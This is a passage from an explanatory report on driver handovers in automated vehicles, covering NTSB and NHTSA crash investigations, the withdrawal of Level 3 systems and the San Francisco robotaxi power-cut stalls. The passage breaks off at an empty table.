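Both crashes happened on roads Ford had approved for hands-free driving. The Philadelphia roadworks had narrowed the lanes to 11 feet, but this was still wide enough for BlueCruise, which did not exclude roadworks as such. The cars were therefore inside the domain Ford had defined, even though Ford's engineers knew the system might not stop for a stationary vehicle there.

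The drivers had more time than the cars used. For a driver who brakes hard, at 8 m/s², the time available to start braking is

time to start braking = (line of sight − braking distance) ÷ speed

In San Antonio, the line of sight was 396 metres and braking to a stop from 74.7 mph would have taken about 70 metres, which left the driver almost 10 seconds to react. In Philadelphia, the line of sight was 160 metres and braking from 71 mph would have taken 63 metres, which left about 3 seconds. At the 45 mph limit, the driver would have had nearly 7 seconds. The swerving car may have hidden the Hyundai for part of that time, and at night a driver also needs time to realise that the lights ahead are not moving. The NTSB nevertheless concluded that both drivers had an adequate opportunity to identify the hazard and at least begin to avoid it.

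The investigators recommended that Ford make its monitor count repeated short glances and detect phones held in the driver's line of sight. They also recommended that BlueCruise work only with emergency braking switched on and allow less speeding. At the time, a driver could turn emergency braking off while using BlueCruise, although neither driver in the crashes had. The car's speed assistance was optional, and drivers could set it to allow up to 20 mph above the limit.

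The NTSB asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring, data recording and automatic crash notification in all new cars capable of Level 2 driving, and repeated an earlier call for built-in alcohol detection. It asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines that include a maximum speed based on what the whole system can handle.

Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and promised to consider the recommendations seriously (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). Its statement is consistent with the findings, since the NTSB criticized how Ford designed the system.

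A separate American standard should make such crashes less severe. From September 2029, emergency braking on most new cars must avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph and must at least activate at up to about 90 mph, including at night. The NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 74 mph that began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. In one study the NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph.

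### Williston, Mountain View and Tempe

The first fatal Level 2 crash that the NTSB investigated happened near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under the trailer of a lorry turning across a divided highway. Tesla intended Autopilot's steering for motorways without cross traffic, so the car was outside its stated ODD, but the software did not prevent the driver from using Autopilot there. NHTSA estimated that the trailer was visible for at least 7 seconds before impact. Neither the driver nor the car braked. According to the NTSB, Autopilot had detected torque on the steering wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes it was active on that trip.

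In March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot crashed on a motorway in Mountain View, California. About 6 seconds before impact, it began to steer out of its lane into the wedge of road between the main carriageway and a left-hand exit. It then accelerated and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The driver had those 6 seconds to notice the car leaving its lane, without a takeover request, but was playing a game on a phone and did not respond. Tesla intended Autopilot for this type of road, so the car met the road-type condition of its stated ODD, and a safeguard enforcing that condition would not have prevented Autopilot's use.

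The car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, the same month was an Uber test vehicle with an ADS still in development. A safety operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it, a task much like that of a Level 2 driver. The car was inside its stated ODD because it was on a test route that Uber had mapped and approved. However, Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. The sensors detected the pedestrian, a woman pushing a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly. It sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the car hit her. The operator had been watching a television programme on a phone and looked up about a second before impact.

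### NHTSA's Autopilot investigation

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after Teslas had repeatedly hit emergency vehicles that had stopped at earlier crash scenes. The agency upgraded the investigation in 2022 to examine crashes, vehicle performance and driver engagement in more depth, as described in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside about half of these, for example because the data were insufficient or another driver was at fault, and found three main patterns in the remaining 467:

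- 211 frontal collisions in which an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe
- 145 cars that left the road in slippery conditions
- 111 cars that left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering

Investigators found 59 crashes in which the hazard had been visible for at least 5 seconds, including 19 in which it had been visible for at least 10. These figures show that many drivers had time to respond and did not, but they do not measure how often other Tesla drivers noticed a similar hazard and braked.

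In 2022, NHTSA examined 16 collisions with emergency and road maintenance vehicles and found that Autopilot had given up control less than a second before impact on average. A driver who was looking elsewhere could do almost nothing in that time. Crash statistics that counted only systems still active at impact would miss crashes in which the system switched off just beforehand. NHTSA's reporting order avoids this because, according to the NTSB, it covers serious crashes in which the driver had used a Level 2 system within the 30 seconds before the crash.

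Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 and fixed them with a software update. It wrote in its recall notice that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", as quoted by NHTSA. Tesla did not accept the regulator's findings but agreed to add warnings, according to Electrek (2024). According to Tesla's description in Teslarati, the update would make visual alerts more prominent, add checks when drivers used automatic steering away from controlled-access highways, and eventually suspend drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

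NHTSA soon doubted that the update was enough, and in April 2024 it opened an investigation into the recall. By then, cars with the update had been in at least 20 crashes. In tests with the cabin camera covered, the agency found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). ABC 17 News reported that owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

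By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or almost 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure measures installation, not whether drivers now watch the road more. In March 2026, NHTSA moved its separate investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, which covers about 3.2 million cars, to the stage that usually precedes a recall. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* lists poor visibility and the adequacy of driver warnings among the regulator's concerns about Tesla's systems.

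### Whether a Level 2 car should refuse to leave its domain

After Williston, the NTSB recommended that six carmakers prevent their Level 2 systems from working in conditions the systems were not designed for. It also asked NHTSA to verify that the carmakers had done so. Ford, which did not yet make Level 2 cars, was not among the six.

In 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing lorry at Delray Beach, Florida, in a crash much like the one at Williston. Tesla told investigators that operating domain limits did not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where the system is suitable. NHTSA did not set up the checks that the NTSB had requested and continued to rely on its power to seek recalls for safety defects.

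The definition of Level 2 partly supports Tesla's argument, and a driver who is watching can judge conditions that a map does not show. In Philadelphia, for example, the Ford's map still gave the normal limit of 55 mph, although signs along the road showed 45. A ban based on an outdated map could also switch off a system that was working well. But making the driver responsible for the car does little to prevent a crash when the driver is not paying attention.

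It also assumes that drivers understand the limits. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes confidential Ford documents from 2018 and 2019, in which company researchers found that some test drivers stopped watching the road or did not respond to warnings to take over. In one early trial, Ford used General Motors' Super Cruise for comparison, and 80% of participants missed critical warning cues when that system disengaged, according to Jacobs in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*. Ford says it improved the displays and messages before releasing BlueCruise and has found no sign of confusion since.

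Ford's BlueCruise shows that a manufacturer can restrict where drivers use Level 2 automation. It allows hands-free driving only on approved roads. The NTSB considers this limit a beneficial safeguard, but it does not cover the hands-on mode, which works on most roads with suitable lane markings and at up to 113 mph.

A restriction by road type would have prevented Autopilot from operating at Williston and Delray Beach. It would have made no difference in Mountain View, San Antonio or Philadelphia, where the cars were on motorways. A lower maximum speed would have been more relevant to the two Ford crashes. If BlueCruise had stopped working above 62 mph, the speed above which its cruise control ignored stationary vehicles, its permitted conditions would have matched its abilities more closely. But drivers would have lost hands-free driving at normal motorway speeds, which is much of what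 they pay for.

American regulators have moved part of the way towards the NTSB's position. The Tesla recall added checks for Autopilot use away from controlled-access highways but did not block the system on those other roads. NHTSA upgraded its BlueCruise investigation in January 2025 and plans to evaluate whether drivers can respond when a situation exceeds the system's limits. If the agency treats a driver's predictable failure to respond as part of a defect, manufacturers will find it harder to argue that the driver was responsible.

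### Successful takeovers and crash rates

Crash investigators can establish in detail why a driver did not brake, but they don't count the drivers who took over in time. Some evidence of successful takeovers comes from complaints. NHTSA identified 32 crashes and 2,004 reports without a crash involving Ford's Level 2 systems. In some of the reports without a crash, drivers described braking hard because the cruise control had not slowed for a stopped or slow vehicle. These counts can't show how often drivers take over successfully, because many of the reports may concern other problems and a driver who brakes early and calmly has little reason to complain.

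Calculating a crash rate per mile requires a complete count of crashes and a record of the distance driven with the system on. Ford has reported more than half a billion miles of hands-free travel and, according to Jacobs, nine crashes in hands-free mode. That would be roughly one crash every 56 million miles, but the count may well be too low. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB.

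Comparisons between manufacturers have the same problem. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 crashes to NHTSA, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35. Tesla learned of most of its crashes through data its cars sent wirelessly, whereas Ford had not designed its data collection to identify such crashes. The NTSB therefore believes that Level 2 crashes are underreported.

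Even a complete count of crashes would have to be compared with crashes on similar roads, because drivers use these systems mainly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. An IIHS study cited by the NTSB compared Nissan and BMW models that had Level 2 systems with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features, and did not find a lower crash rate in the cars with Level 2. The study grouped cars by their equipment, so it does not give the crash rate while the Level 2 system was in use.

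In 2017, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require manufacturers to report the miles driven with these systems on. The NTSB closed that recommendation in 2026 as unfulfilled and replaced it with one on recording data in each car, which does not cover mileage.

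## Level 3 cars in service and disengagement records

Most of the drivers in these crashes were using Level 2 systems and should have been watching the road. A Level 3 car lets the driver read until it issues a takeover request, so records from Level 3 cars in everyday use would be the most direct evidence about handovers. But few people have owned a Level 3 car. In October 2026, no passenger cars with "eyes-off" automation were in production, according to *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’* (2026), an Associated Press story on KSAT.

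### Where Level 3 has been sold or approved

Honda was the first to put a Level 3 car into service, in March 2021, when it began leasing 100 Legend saloons in Japan with a system for motorway traffic jams. Mercedes-Benz followed in Germany in 2022 with Drive Pilot, whose written conditions excluded darkness, rain and roadworks. Nevada certified Drive Pilot in January 2023, as Mercedes-Benz announced in *Certification for SAE Level 3 system for U.S. market* (2023). California certified it by June, according to CollisionWeek's *Mercedes-Benz Receives First California Certification for Production Vehicle SAE Level 3* (2023).

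BMW offered its Personal Pilot L3 in the 7 Series in Germany from 2024. Unlike Drive Pilot, it worked in the dark, according to BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023). BMWBLOG lists roadworks, toll plazas, rain and wintry conditions below 3°C among the system's exclusions, so German owners could not use it on many winter mornings.

| Car | Place | Top speed under Level 3 | Users |
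|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Legend | Japan | About 50 km/h | Lessees of 100 cars |
| Mercedes-Benz S-Class and EQS | Germany | 60 km/h, later 95 km/h | Buyers |
| Mercedes-Benz S-Class and EQS | Nevada and California | 40 mph (64 km/h) | Subscribers |
| BMW 7 Series | Germany | 60 km/h | Buyers |
| Arcfox Alpha S | Beijing | 80 km/h | Pilot operators |
| Changan electric saloon | Chongqing | 50 km/h | Pilot operators |

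China approved the last two models on 15 December 2025. Both must stay in a single lane, and the Changan may drive itself only in congested traffic, according to TechNode's *China grants market access to its first batch of L3 autonomous driving* (2025). The approval made the cars eligible for official licence plates, but consumers could not drive them. They could only book a ride through an app, a Changan manager said in People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving*. The fallback user in these cars therefore works for the pilot programme and is probably better prepared for a takeover request than an owner would be.

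Changan's general manager, Zhao Fei, expects Level 3 cars to reach mass production by 2027, according to Gasgoo's *Zhao Fei* (2026).

### Why Mercedes-Benz and BMW stopped

Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class it presented in January 2026, according to electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026). BMW planned to drop its Level 3 system from the updated 7 Series in April, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). Stellantis shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025.

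The narrow domains made the systems hard to sell. S&P Global, a market analysis company, describes a package that cost €6,000 to €7,000, worked in good weather on approved German motorways and regularly switched itself off. Few countries had brought the UN rules for faster Level 3 driving into national law. In the United States, Mercedes-Benz had to go through a separate certification process in each state, according to the trade publication WardsAuto.

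A system that often reaches the edge of its domain issues many takeover requests. Each request interrupts the driver and creates another chance of a poor handover. But frequent requests also give the driver practice, and simulator experiments suggest that practice makes people faster at taking over. Owners of a system with a wider domain would have longer to read between requests but would get less practice.

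A Level 3 motorway system also costs up to $1.5 billion to develop, about twice as much as a Level 2 system that also works on city streets, according to a McKinsey survey reported by Reuters in TimesLIVE. Part of the difference is hardware. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes-Benz would have to add backup steering, braking and power to turn its newest Level 2 system into a Level 3 one, because a Level 3 car has to keep driving after a component fails.

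Liability is the least settled of the reasons. S&P Global states that the manufacturer is liable at Level 3, while a law journal article cited by Reuters calls the question murky. City News Service's *A Big Leap in Chinese Autonomous Driving Has Arrived, With Caveats* reports that Chinese rules adopted in June 2025 make the carmaker primarily responsible while the system is driving, and the driver liable only after failing to respond to a takeover request. A UBS analyst quoted there expects disputes over whether the operating conditions were met when a crash happened. Carmakers store the logs needed to settle such disputes, so drivers may find it hard to prove that the system failed.

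None of these reasons involves owners failing to take over. BMW's head of development said in March 2026 that demand was too low for Level 3 to be profitable. Perez's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* quotes Mercedes-Benz's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, as saying that a company which is too early has to work on "what the customer really wants". The retreat is therefore good evidence that the first Level 3 cars sold badly, but we can infer little from it about whether their handovers were safe.

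*BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026), from the technology consultancy TechInsights, argues that demand only partly explains the retreat and that BMW had "managed rather than solved" the handover problem. One way to manage it is to limit the system to a narrow domain such as slow traffic jams, where a car that stops in its lane because nobody took over behaves much like the cars around it.

Both companies now concentrate on Level 2 systems that work on more roads and at higher speeds. BMW's allows hands-off driving on motorways at up to 130 km/h. The driver has to supervise the car throughout, and can't read a newspaper until a takeover request as in a Level 3 car. In the studies of complacency, people were bad at supervising systems that rarely make mistakes.

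### Whether the handover is workable

Ford and General Motors (GM), by contrast, plan to introduce eyes-off systems. Ford plans one for affordable electric cars from 2028. GM will start with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, then add large SUVs and pickups, and later crossovers, but it gave no dates for the later models (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*).

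Doug Field, who leads Ford's electric vehicle programme, argues that eyes-off driving can save people time immediately and at an affordable price. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at the research firm Telemetry, told the Associated Press that people will pay more once they no longer have to watch the road. He expects several companies to launch systems around 2028 that work at motorway speeds and on more roads than earlier ones.

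John Krafcik, a former head of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, told Reuters that carmakers and customers who have tried Level 3 find "the juice isn't worth the squeeze". Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, says the technical difficulty is that the system has to detect that it needs a person, warn that person and keep driving until they take over. Smith thinks this requires at least 6 seconds and probably much more. At 70 mph, a car covers 188 metres in 6 seconds. Smith would prefer Level 4 systems with domains large enough to be useful.

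When Mercedes-Benz was bringing Drive Pilot to the United States, the safety researcher Philip Koopman raised a concern about trust, telling Good Morning America that "people are wired to trust things from a tech point of view."

GM is using a simulator in Michigan to test how drivers take over from the car. Hundreds of volunteers have taken part, and GM measures their gaze, heart rate and stress, and how many seconds they need to take full control. Some play Candy Crush, because the researchers found that people become absorbed in it and want a high score. GM also checks that drivers do not take over when they don't need to. Such tests can help engineers choose a time budget and design a clearer signal, but they cannot show how often a real car will fail to request a takeover.

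Much of the disagreement is about what the car can do if the driver does not respond to a takeover request. If it can always reach a safe place and stop, a missed request only delays the driver and perhaps embarrasses them. But a car that can always do this is close to Level 4, and its maker might have little reason to keep requiring a fallback user. If the car can stop safely only in some places, safety elsewhere depends on a driver who may be reading a newspaper.

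A wider domain reduces the number of handovers but makes each one harder. The planned systems would not have to return control whenever a jam cleared, as the 60 km/h version of Drive Pilot did. But braking distance grows with the square of speed, so stopping from 70 mph takes about three times as far as from Drive Pilot's American limit of 40 mph:

(70 ÷ 40)² ≈ 3.1

Critics have the stronger case on silent failures, but supporters have it on planned exits, because a map lets the car request a takeover early enough to stop if nobody responds. The first Level 3 cars kept speeds low, which limited the harm from both missed requests and silent failures. Nobody has yet shown that a car can limit that harm as well at motorway speed when its owner has stopped watching the road.

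Early in 2026, Mercedes-Benz was still planning a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph, according to WardsAuto. Burzer has since said the company intends to go straight to Level 4, some time after 2030.

### Crash reports and public trials

In the United States, manufacturers must report a crash to NHTSA if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash caused injury or enough damage. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, counted 1,493 such crashes between July 2021 and June 2025. Four involved Level 3 prototypes. The count may not include customers' Level 3 cars, because it has no separate category for them and Espeland describes the systems studied as Level 4 and Level 5.

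NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains other limits of the data. As with Level 2 crashes, companies do not have to report fleet sizes or mileage, so no one can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Some companies have confused Level 2 systems with ADSs in their reports. A company may also ask NHTSA to keep confidential whether the vehicle was inside its ODD, one of the most useful facts for studying handovers.

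California's Department of Motor Vehicles keeps a separate list of collisions involving test vehicles. It had received 915 collision reports by 9 January 2026. The list includes 11 reports from Mercedes-Benz, dated between May 2022 and February 2025, but does not show whether Level 3 was on in each case.

A user of a Tesla owners' forum, Daniel in SD, posted the text of two Mercedes-Benz crash reports. In one, a Drive Pilot test car was in stop-and-go traffic at 15 to 20 mph when a lorry in the next lane moved towards it. The car braked to a standstill, and another lorry hit it from behind. In the other, the driver switched Level 3 off to leave the motorway and slowed to look for a gap. About 10 seconds later, an SUV hit the car from behind. Nobody was hurt in either crash.

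Neither report mentions a takeover request. The second crash happened soon after a handover, within the time that drivers in the Leeds simulator took to steer steadily again, but the report attributes the crash to the SUV's slow response and doesn't suggest that the handover contributed.

China's pilot fleets are another possible source. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that the Arcfox cars had covered more than 150,000 km by 16 October 2026, but gives no figures for takeovers. Even if the drivers had responded to every request, that distance would be too short to show that missed requests are very rare. With no events in 150,000 km, the highest rate consistent with the record at 95% confidence is about

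3 ÷ 150,000 km = 1 per 50,000 km

An owner who drove 10,000 km a year under Level 3 could then still miss a request every five years.

Two large European research projects have also put automated cars on public roads. L3Pilot ran from 2017 to 2021 and tested Level 3 functions in several countries. Its successor, Hi-Drive, worked on extending operational design domains so that automation would switch off less often. Trials like these can show how often a system reaches its limits and how people feel about using it. They show less about missed takeover requests, because safety drivers ride in the prototypes to prevent the dangerous outcomes that researchers would need to count.

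The lack of reported crashes after missed requests in customers' Level 3 cars is therefore little reassurance. After a missed request, the car normally stops in its lane with its hazard lights on, according to California Highway Patrol's *Interaction with SAE Level 3 Autonomous Vehicles*. Unless another vehicle hits it, nobody has to file a crash report. To calculate how often drivers fail to respond, researchers would need the number of requests, the response to each one and the distance driven under Level 3. Crash databases do not supply much of this information, but the cars' own records could.

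### California's disengagement reports

A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving during a test. California required companies testing automated vehicles on its public roads to report their disengagements every year, along with the distance driven. Companies had to report a disengagement by either the system or the driver if the technology had failed or if safety required the test driver to take over at once. They did not have to report when a driver switched the system off at the end of a test.

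Companies are hard to compare by miles per disengagement, because the figure depends heavily on where each company tests. Suppose two companies use identical software that needs help once in 1,000 miles in the suburbs and once in 100 miles in the city centre. If each drives 10,000 miles, one entirely in the suburbs and the other entirely in the city centre, the first will report about 10 disengagements and the second about 100.

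| Company | Suburban miles | City miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9 + 10 = 19 | 526 |
| B | 1,000 | 9,000 | 1 + 90 = 91 | 110 |

Company A appears almost five times as good although the software is the same.

Companies also have to judge whether safety required the driver to take over. A cautious driver who takes over early may prevent a crash, or may interrupt a manoeuvre that the car would have completed safely. A company that tells its drivers to wait longer will report fewer disengagements, but its testing may be more dangerous. Changes in one company's figures over time are somewhat easier to interpret than differences between companies, if its routes and instructions to drivers stay the same.

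These reports covered test vehicles, so they did not include takeovers in customers' Drive Pilot cars. A bill in the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session proposed extending the reporting to deployed vehicles. This could have produced the missing record of Level 3 handovers in ordinary use, if the final definition had included routine takeover requests.

### How quickly test drivers took over

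Test fleets can also provide takeover times from real roads. According to Liang and colleagues, Favarò and colleagues (2019) analysed 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, whose mean takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds from these data, less than half the 2.72-second average across mostly simulator-based studies.

The overall average mainly describes the companies with the fastest drivers. If all four had counted equally, the lowest possible average would have been

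(0.83 + 0.83 + 0.83 + 3.10) ÷ 4 ≈ 1.40 seconds

The average could be 1.14 seconds only if companies with short times supplied most of the cases. The company with the 3.10-second mean could have supplied at most about 14% of them. The differences between companies may reflect their drivers, roads or how they measured the time, so they cannot be used to rank the companies' systems.

Liang and colleagues use the gap between 1.14 and 2.72 seconds to illustrate how real cars can differ from simulators, but the drivers' tasks are at least as likely to explain it. A test driver is trained and paid to watch the road, usually keeps both hands free, and may already suspect that the car is about to make a mistake. They can take over without first working out what is happening. Many participants in the simulator studies had to look up from a game or a tablet.

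A time budget based on test drivers would be much too short for a Level 3 owner. The older drivers who read aloud in Li and colleagues' simulator averaged 4.33 seconds, 3.2 seconds longer than the test drivers. A car at 130 km/h travels 115 metres in those extra 3.2 seconds.

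## Driverless fleets that stop or ask a remote human

A driverless taxi has no test driver or owner on board who can take the wheel. At Level 4, the system has to reach a safe stop without a driver's help. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) point out in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* that some cars may have to keep driving with reduced abilities after a fault, which can require different hardware from only pulling over.

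People still help driverless cars from a distance. In remote assistance, which Waymo relies on, a person gives the car advice or a confirmation but does not steer. In remote driving, a person operates the steering and brakes over a wireless link.

### A request for remote assistance

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes an exchange about cones much like those in the German traffic jam. Together with a letter from Waymo published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), it gives the following sequence:

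1. A car approaches a construction site with an unusual arrangement of cones. The software cannot tell with confidence which lane they close, so it sends a question. It remains in control of the car and keeps working on the problem.
2. Waymo's system assigns the question to a free agent with certification for that type of request.
3. The agent looks at live video from the car's cameras and a three-dimensional view of what the car has detected. The agent can also rewind the video.
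4. The agent indicates which lane is closed. In harder cases, the agent can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path.
5. The software checks the answer against the latest sensor data and follows or rejects it. If a cyclist is about to enter the proposed path, for example, the car waits.
6. The agent returns to the pool. If the car still cannot continue, Waymo sends someone to collect it.

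An exchange between a car and a remote agent takes seconds on average, and the software usually resolves the question before the agent answers. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The agents do not monitor the cars continuously, so they are unlikely to catch a silent failure.

An agent can also give a wrong answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from an agent and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Software can reject a path that its sensors show is blocked, but it may have little basis for rejecting an answer about a scene it could not interpret.

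All seven companies in the Senate report refused to disclose how often remote agents help their cars. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its system drives, because so many are resolved without an agent's help.

### Remote driving

Remote driving is much more sensitive to delays in the connection. Before a remote driver's command takes effect, the car travels

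distance = speed × (video delay + driver's reaction time + command delay)

The connection between Waymo's cars and its remote agents in the United States has a median delay of about 0.15 seconds in each direction. If a remote driver had the same connection and took 1 second to react, a car at 35 mph would travel about 20 metres before it began to brake, including almost 5 metres due to the connection delay. In remote assistance, the car can brake by itself during the delay.

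Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has a tool that lets a remote agent prompt a stopped car to move from a fast lane onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but by February 2026 it had used the tool only in training. Tesla lets its remote operators drive its cars at up to 10 mph.

In *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains*, Hans, Walter and Adamy (2025) studied 14 trained remote drivers who covered 24,221.5 km on public streets in Las Vegas from a control station with three screens, a steering wheel and pedals. The ODD was limited to streets with speed limits of up to 35 mph, in daylight and dry weather, with a reliable connection. The cars used technology from Vay, which runs a remotely driven car-sharing service and employs two of the three researchers.

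Abrupt braking, acceleration and steering became less common as the drivers gained experience, up to about 600 km, but slightly more common again between 800 and 1,000 km. The drivers' average speed rose mainly over the first 300 km and levelled off at roughly 21 to 25 km/h. These figures are uncertain because there were only 14 drivers.

Hans and colleagues also compared drivers trained for a particular area with drivers who had only general training. The area-trained drivers steered sharply to the left once every 110 km, compared with once every 19 km for the others. Familiarity with the roads may explain much of this difference. The area-trained drivers together drove about 1,833 km in an area with only 9 km of streets, covering the same streets about 200 times, while the others drove about 1,670 km in an area with 1,767 km of streets.

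The study shows that trained people can drive remotely in favourable conditions, but it does not measure how quickly or how well they would take over a driverless car stuck somewhere unfamiliar.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes requests confirmation from a remote human agent that the car may cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

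In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that the cars had few problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests to remote agents rose far above their usual level, and the agents took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking its cars or calling them back.

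The published figures count different things. The city's figures come from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) and from the county transportation authority (SFCTA), which reported on a public hearing in March.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 829 | Waymo cars in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 p.m. | Waymo |
| 1,593 | Stops of two minutes or more that Waymo logged as needing outside help | Waymo |
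| At least 63 | Cases in which someone had to retrieve a car | SFCTA |
| 42 | Separate incidents that the city identified from calls and staff reports | SFMTA |

SFCTA's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis appears to count stops rather than cars. There were 1,593 stops and 829 cars in the area, an average of 1.9 stops per car. Waymo has not published how many different cars stalled, so the only firm upper limit is 829. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and more than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself.

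A small number of stationary cars still caused serious delays. One blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Others blocked fire crews on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. A city transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. SFMTA warns that its records leave out many incidents because staff were busy with the emergency.

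A small shortage of agents can cause long waits. Suppose 20 agents are available and each request takes 30 seconds, so together they answer 40 a minute. If the cars send 50 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After 10 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait

100 ÷ 40 = 2.5 minutes

A stopped car can also hold up others. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have had to move them in a particular order. Doing so is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately.

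Waymo plans its staffing from past requests by city and time of day, along with expected trips and mileage. This works well when cars need help for unrelated reasons, but a power cut causes hundreds of cars to request help at once. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage shows remote assistance needs to be regulated.

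Koopman's description fits the evidence. The software could usually handle each dark junction, but there was not enough help for the fleet as a whole. An ODD that describes only the conditions around one car leaves out how many other cars are waiting for an agent.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so cars there need fewer confirmations. At the hearing, it described extra training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. Reducing confirmations is reasonable if agents nearly always approve the car's plan. Senator Markey asked Waymo how often an agent's answer changes that plan, but the company gave no figure.

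The city wants state regulators to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, and joint exercises to test them. In May 2026, state officials asked Waymo for more information about protecting riders during disruptions. They approved its expansion to more of California in August, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). San Diego's transit agency had cited the power cut in a protest against the expansion, but the officials ruled that road safety was a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

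### When stopping or pulling over causes harm

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over. The pedestrian was still under the car, which dragged her about 20 feet. Regulators withdrew Cruise's permit, and the company eventually stopped operating, as iTiger's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* recounts.

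Pulling over after a crash normally reduces risk because it takes the car out of traffic. In this crash, it added to the pedestrian's injuries because the software did not recognise where she was. Waymo's cars are also designed to pull over when they detect a collision, even if no agent has confirmed it. This protects passengers if the connection fails, but it makes safety depend on whether the software can detect a person under or beside the car.

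A stopped car can also cause harm. In early 2026, a stationary Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. A police officer had to get in and drive the car away, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct such a car with hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's microphone, and may finally have to move it themselves, all of which takes them away from the emergency.

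No single fallback is safe in every situation. After a crash, a car should stay where it is if someone may be underneath it, but if it is blocking an ambulance, it should move as soon as it safely can.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its managers expected rare events on freeways to differ from those in cities, and they mentioned construction and police activity (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

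The table combines Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), and *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong that describes the recall documents.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
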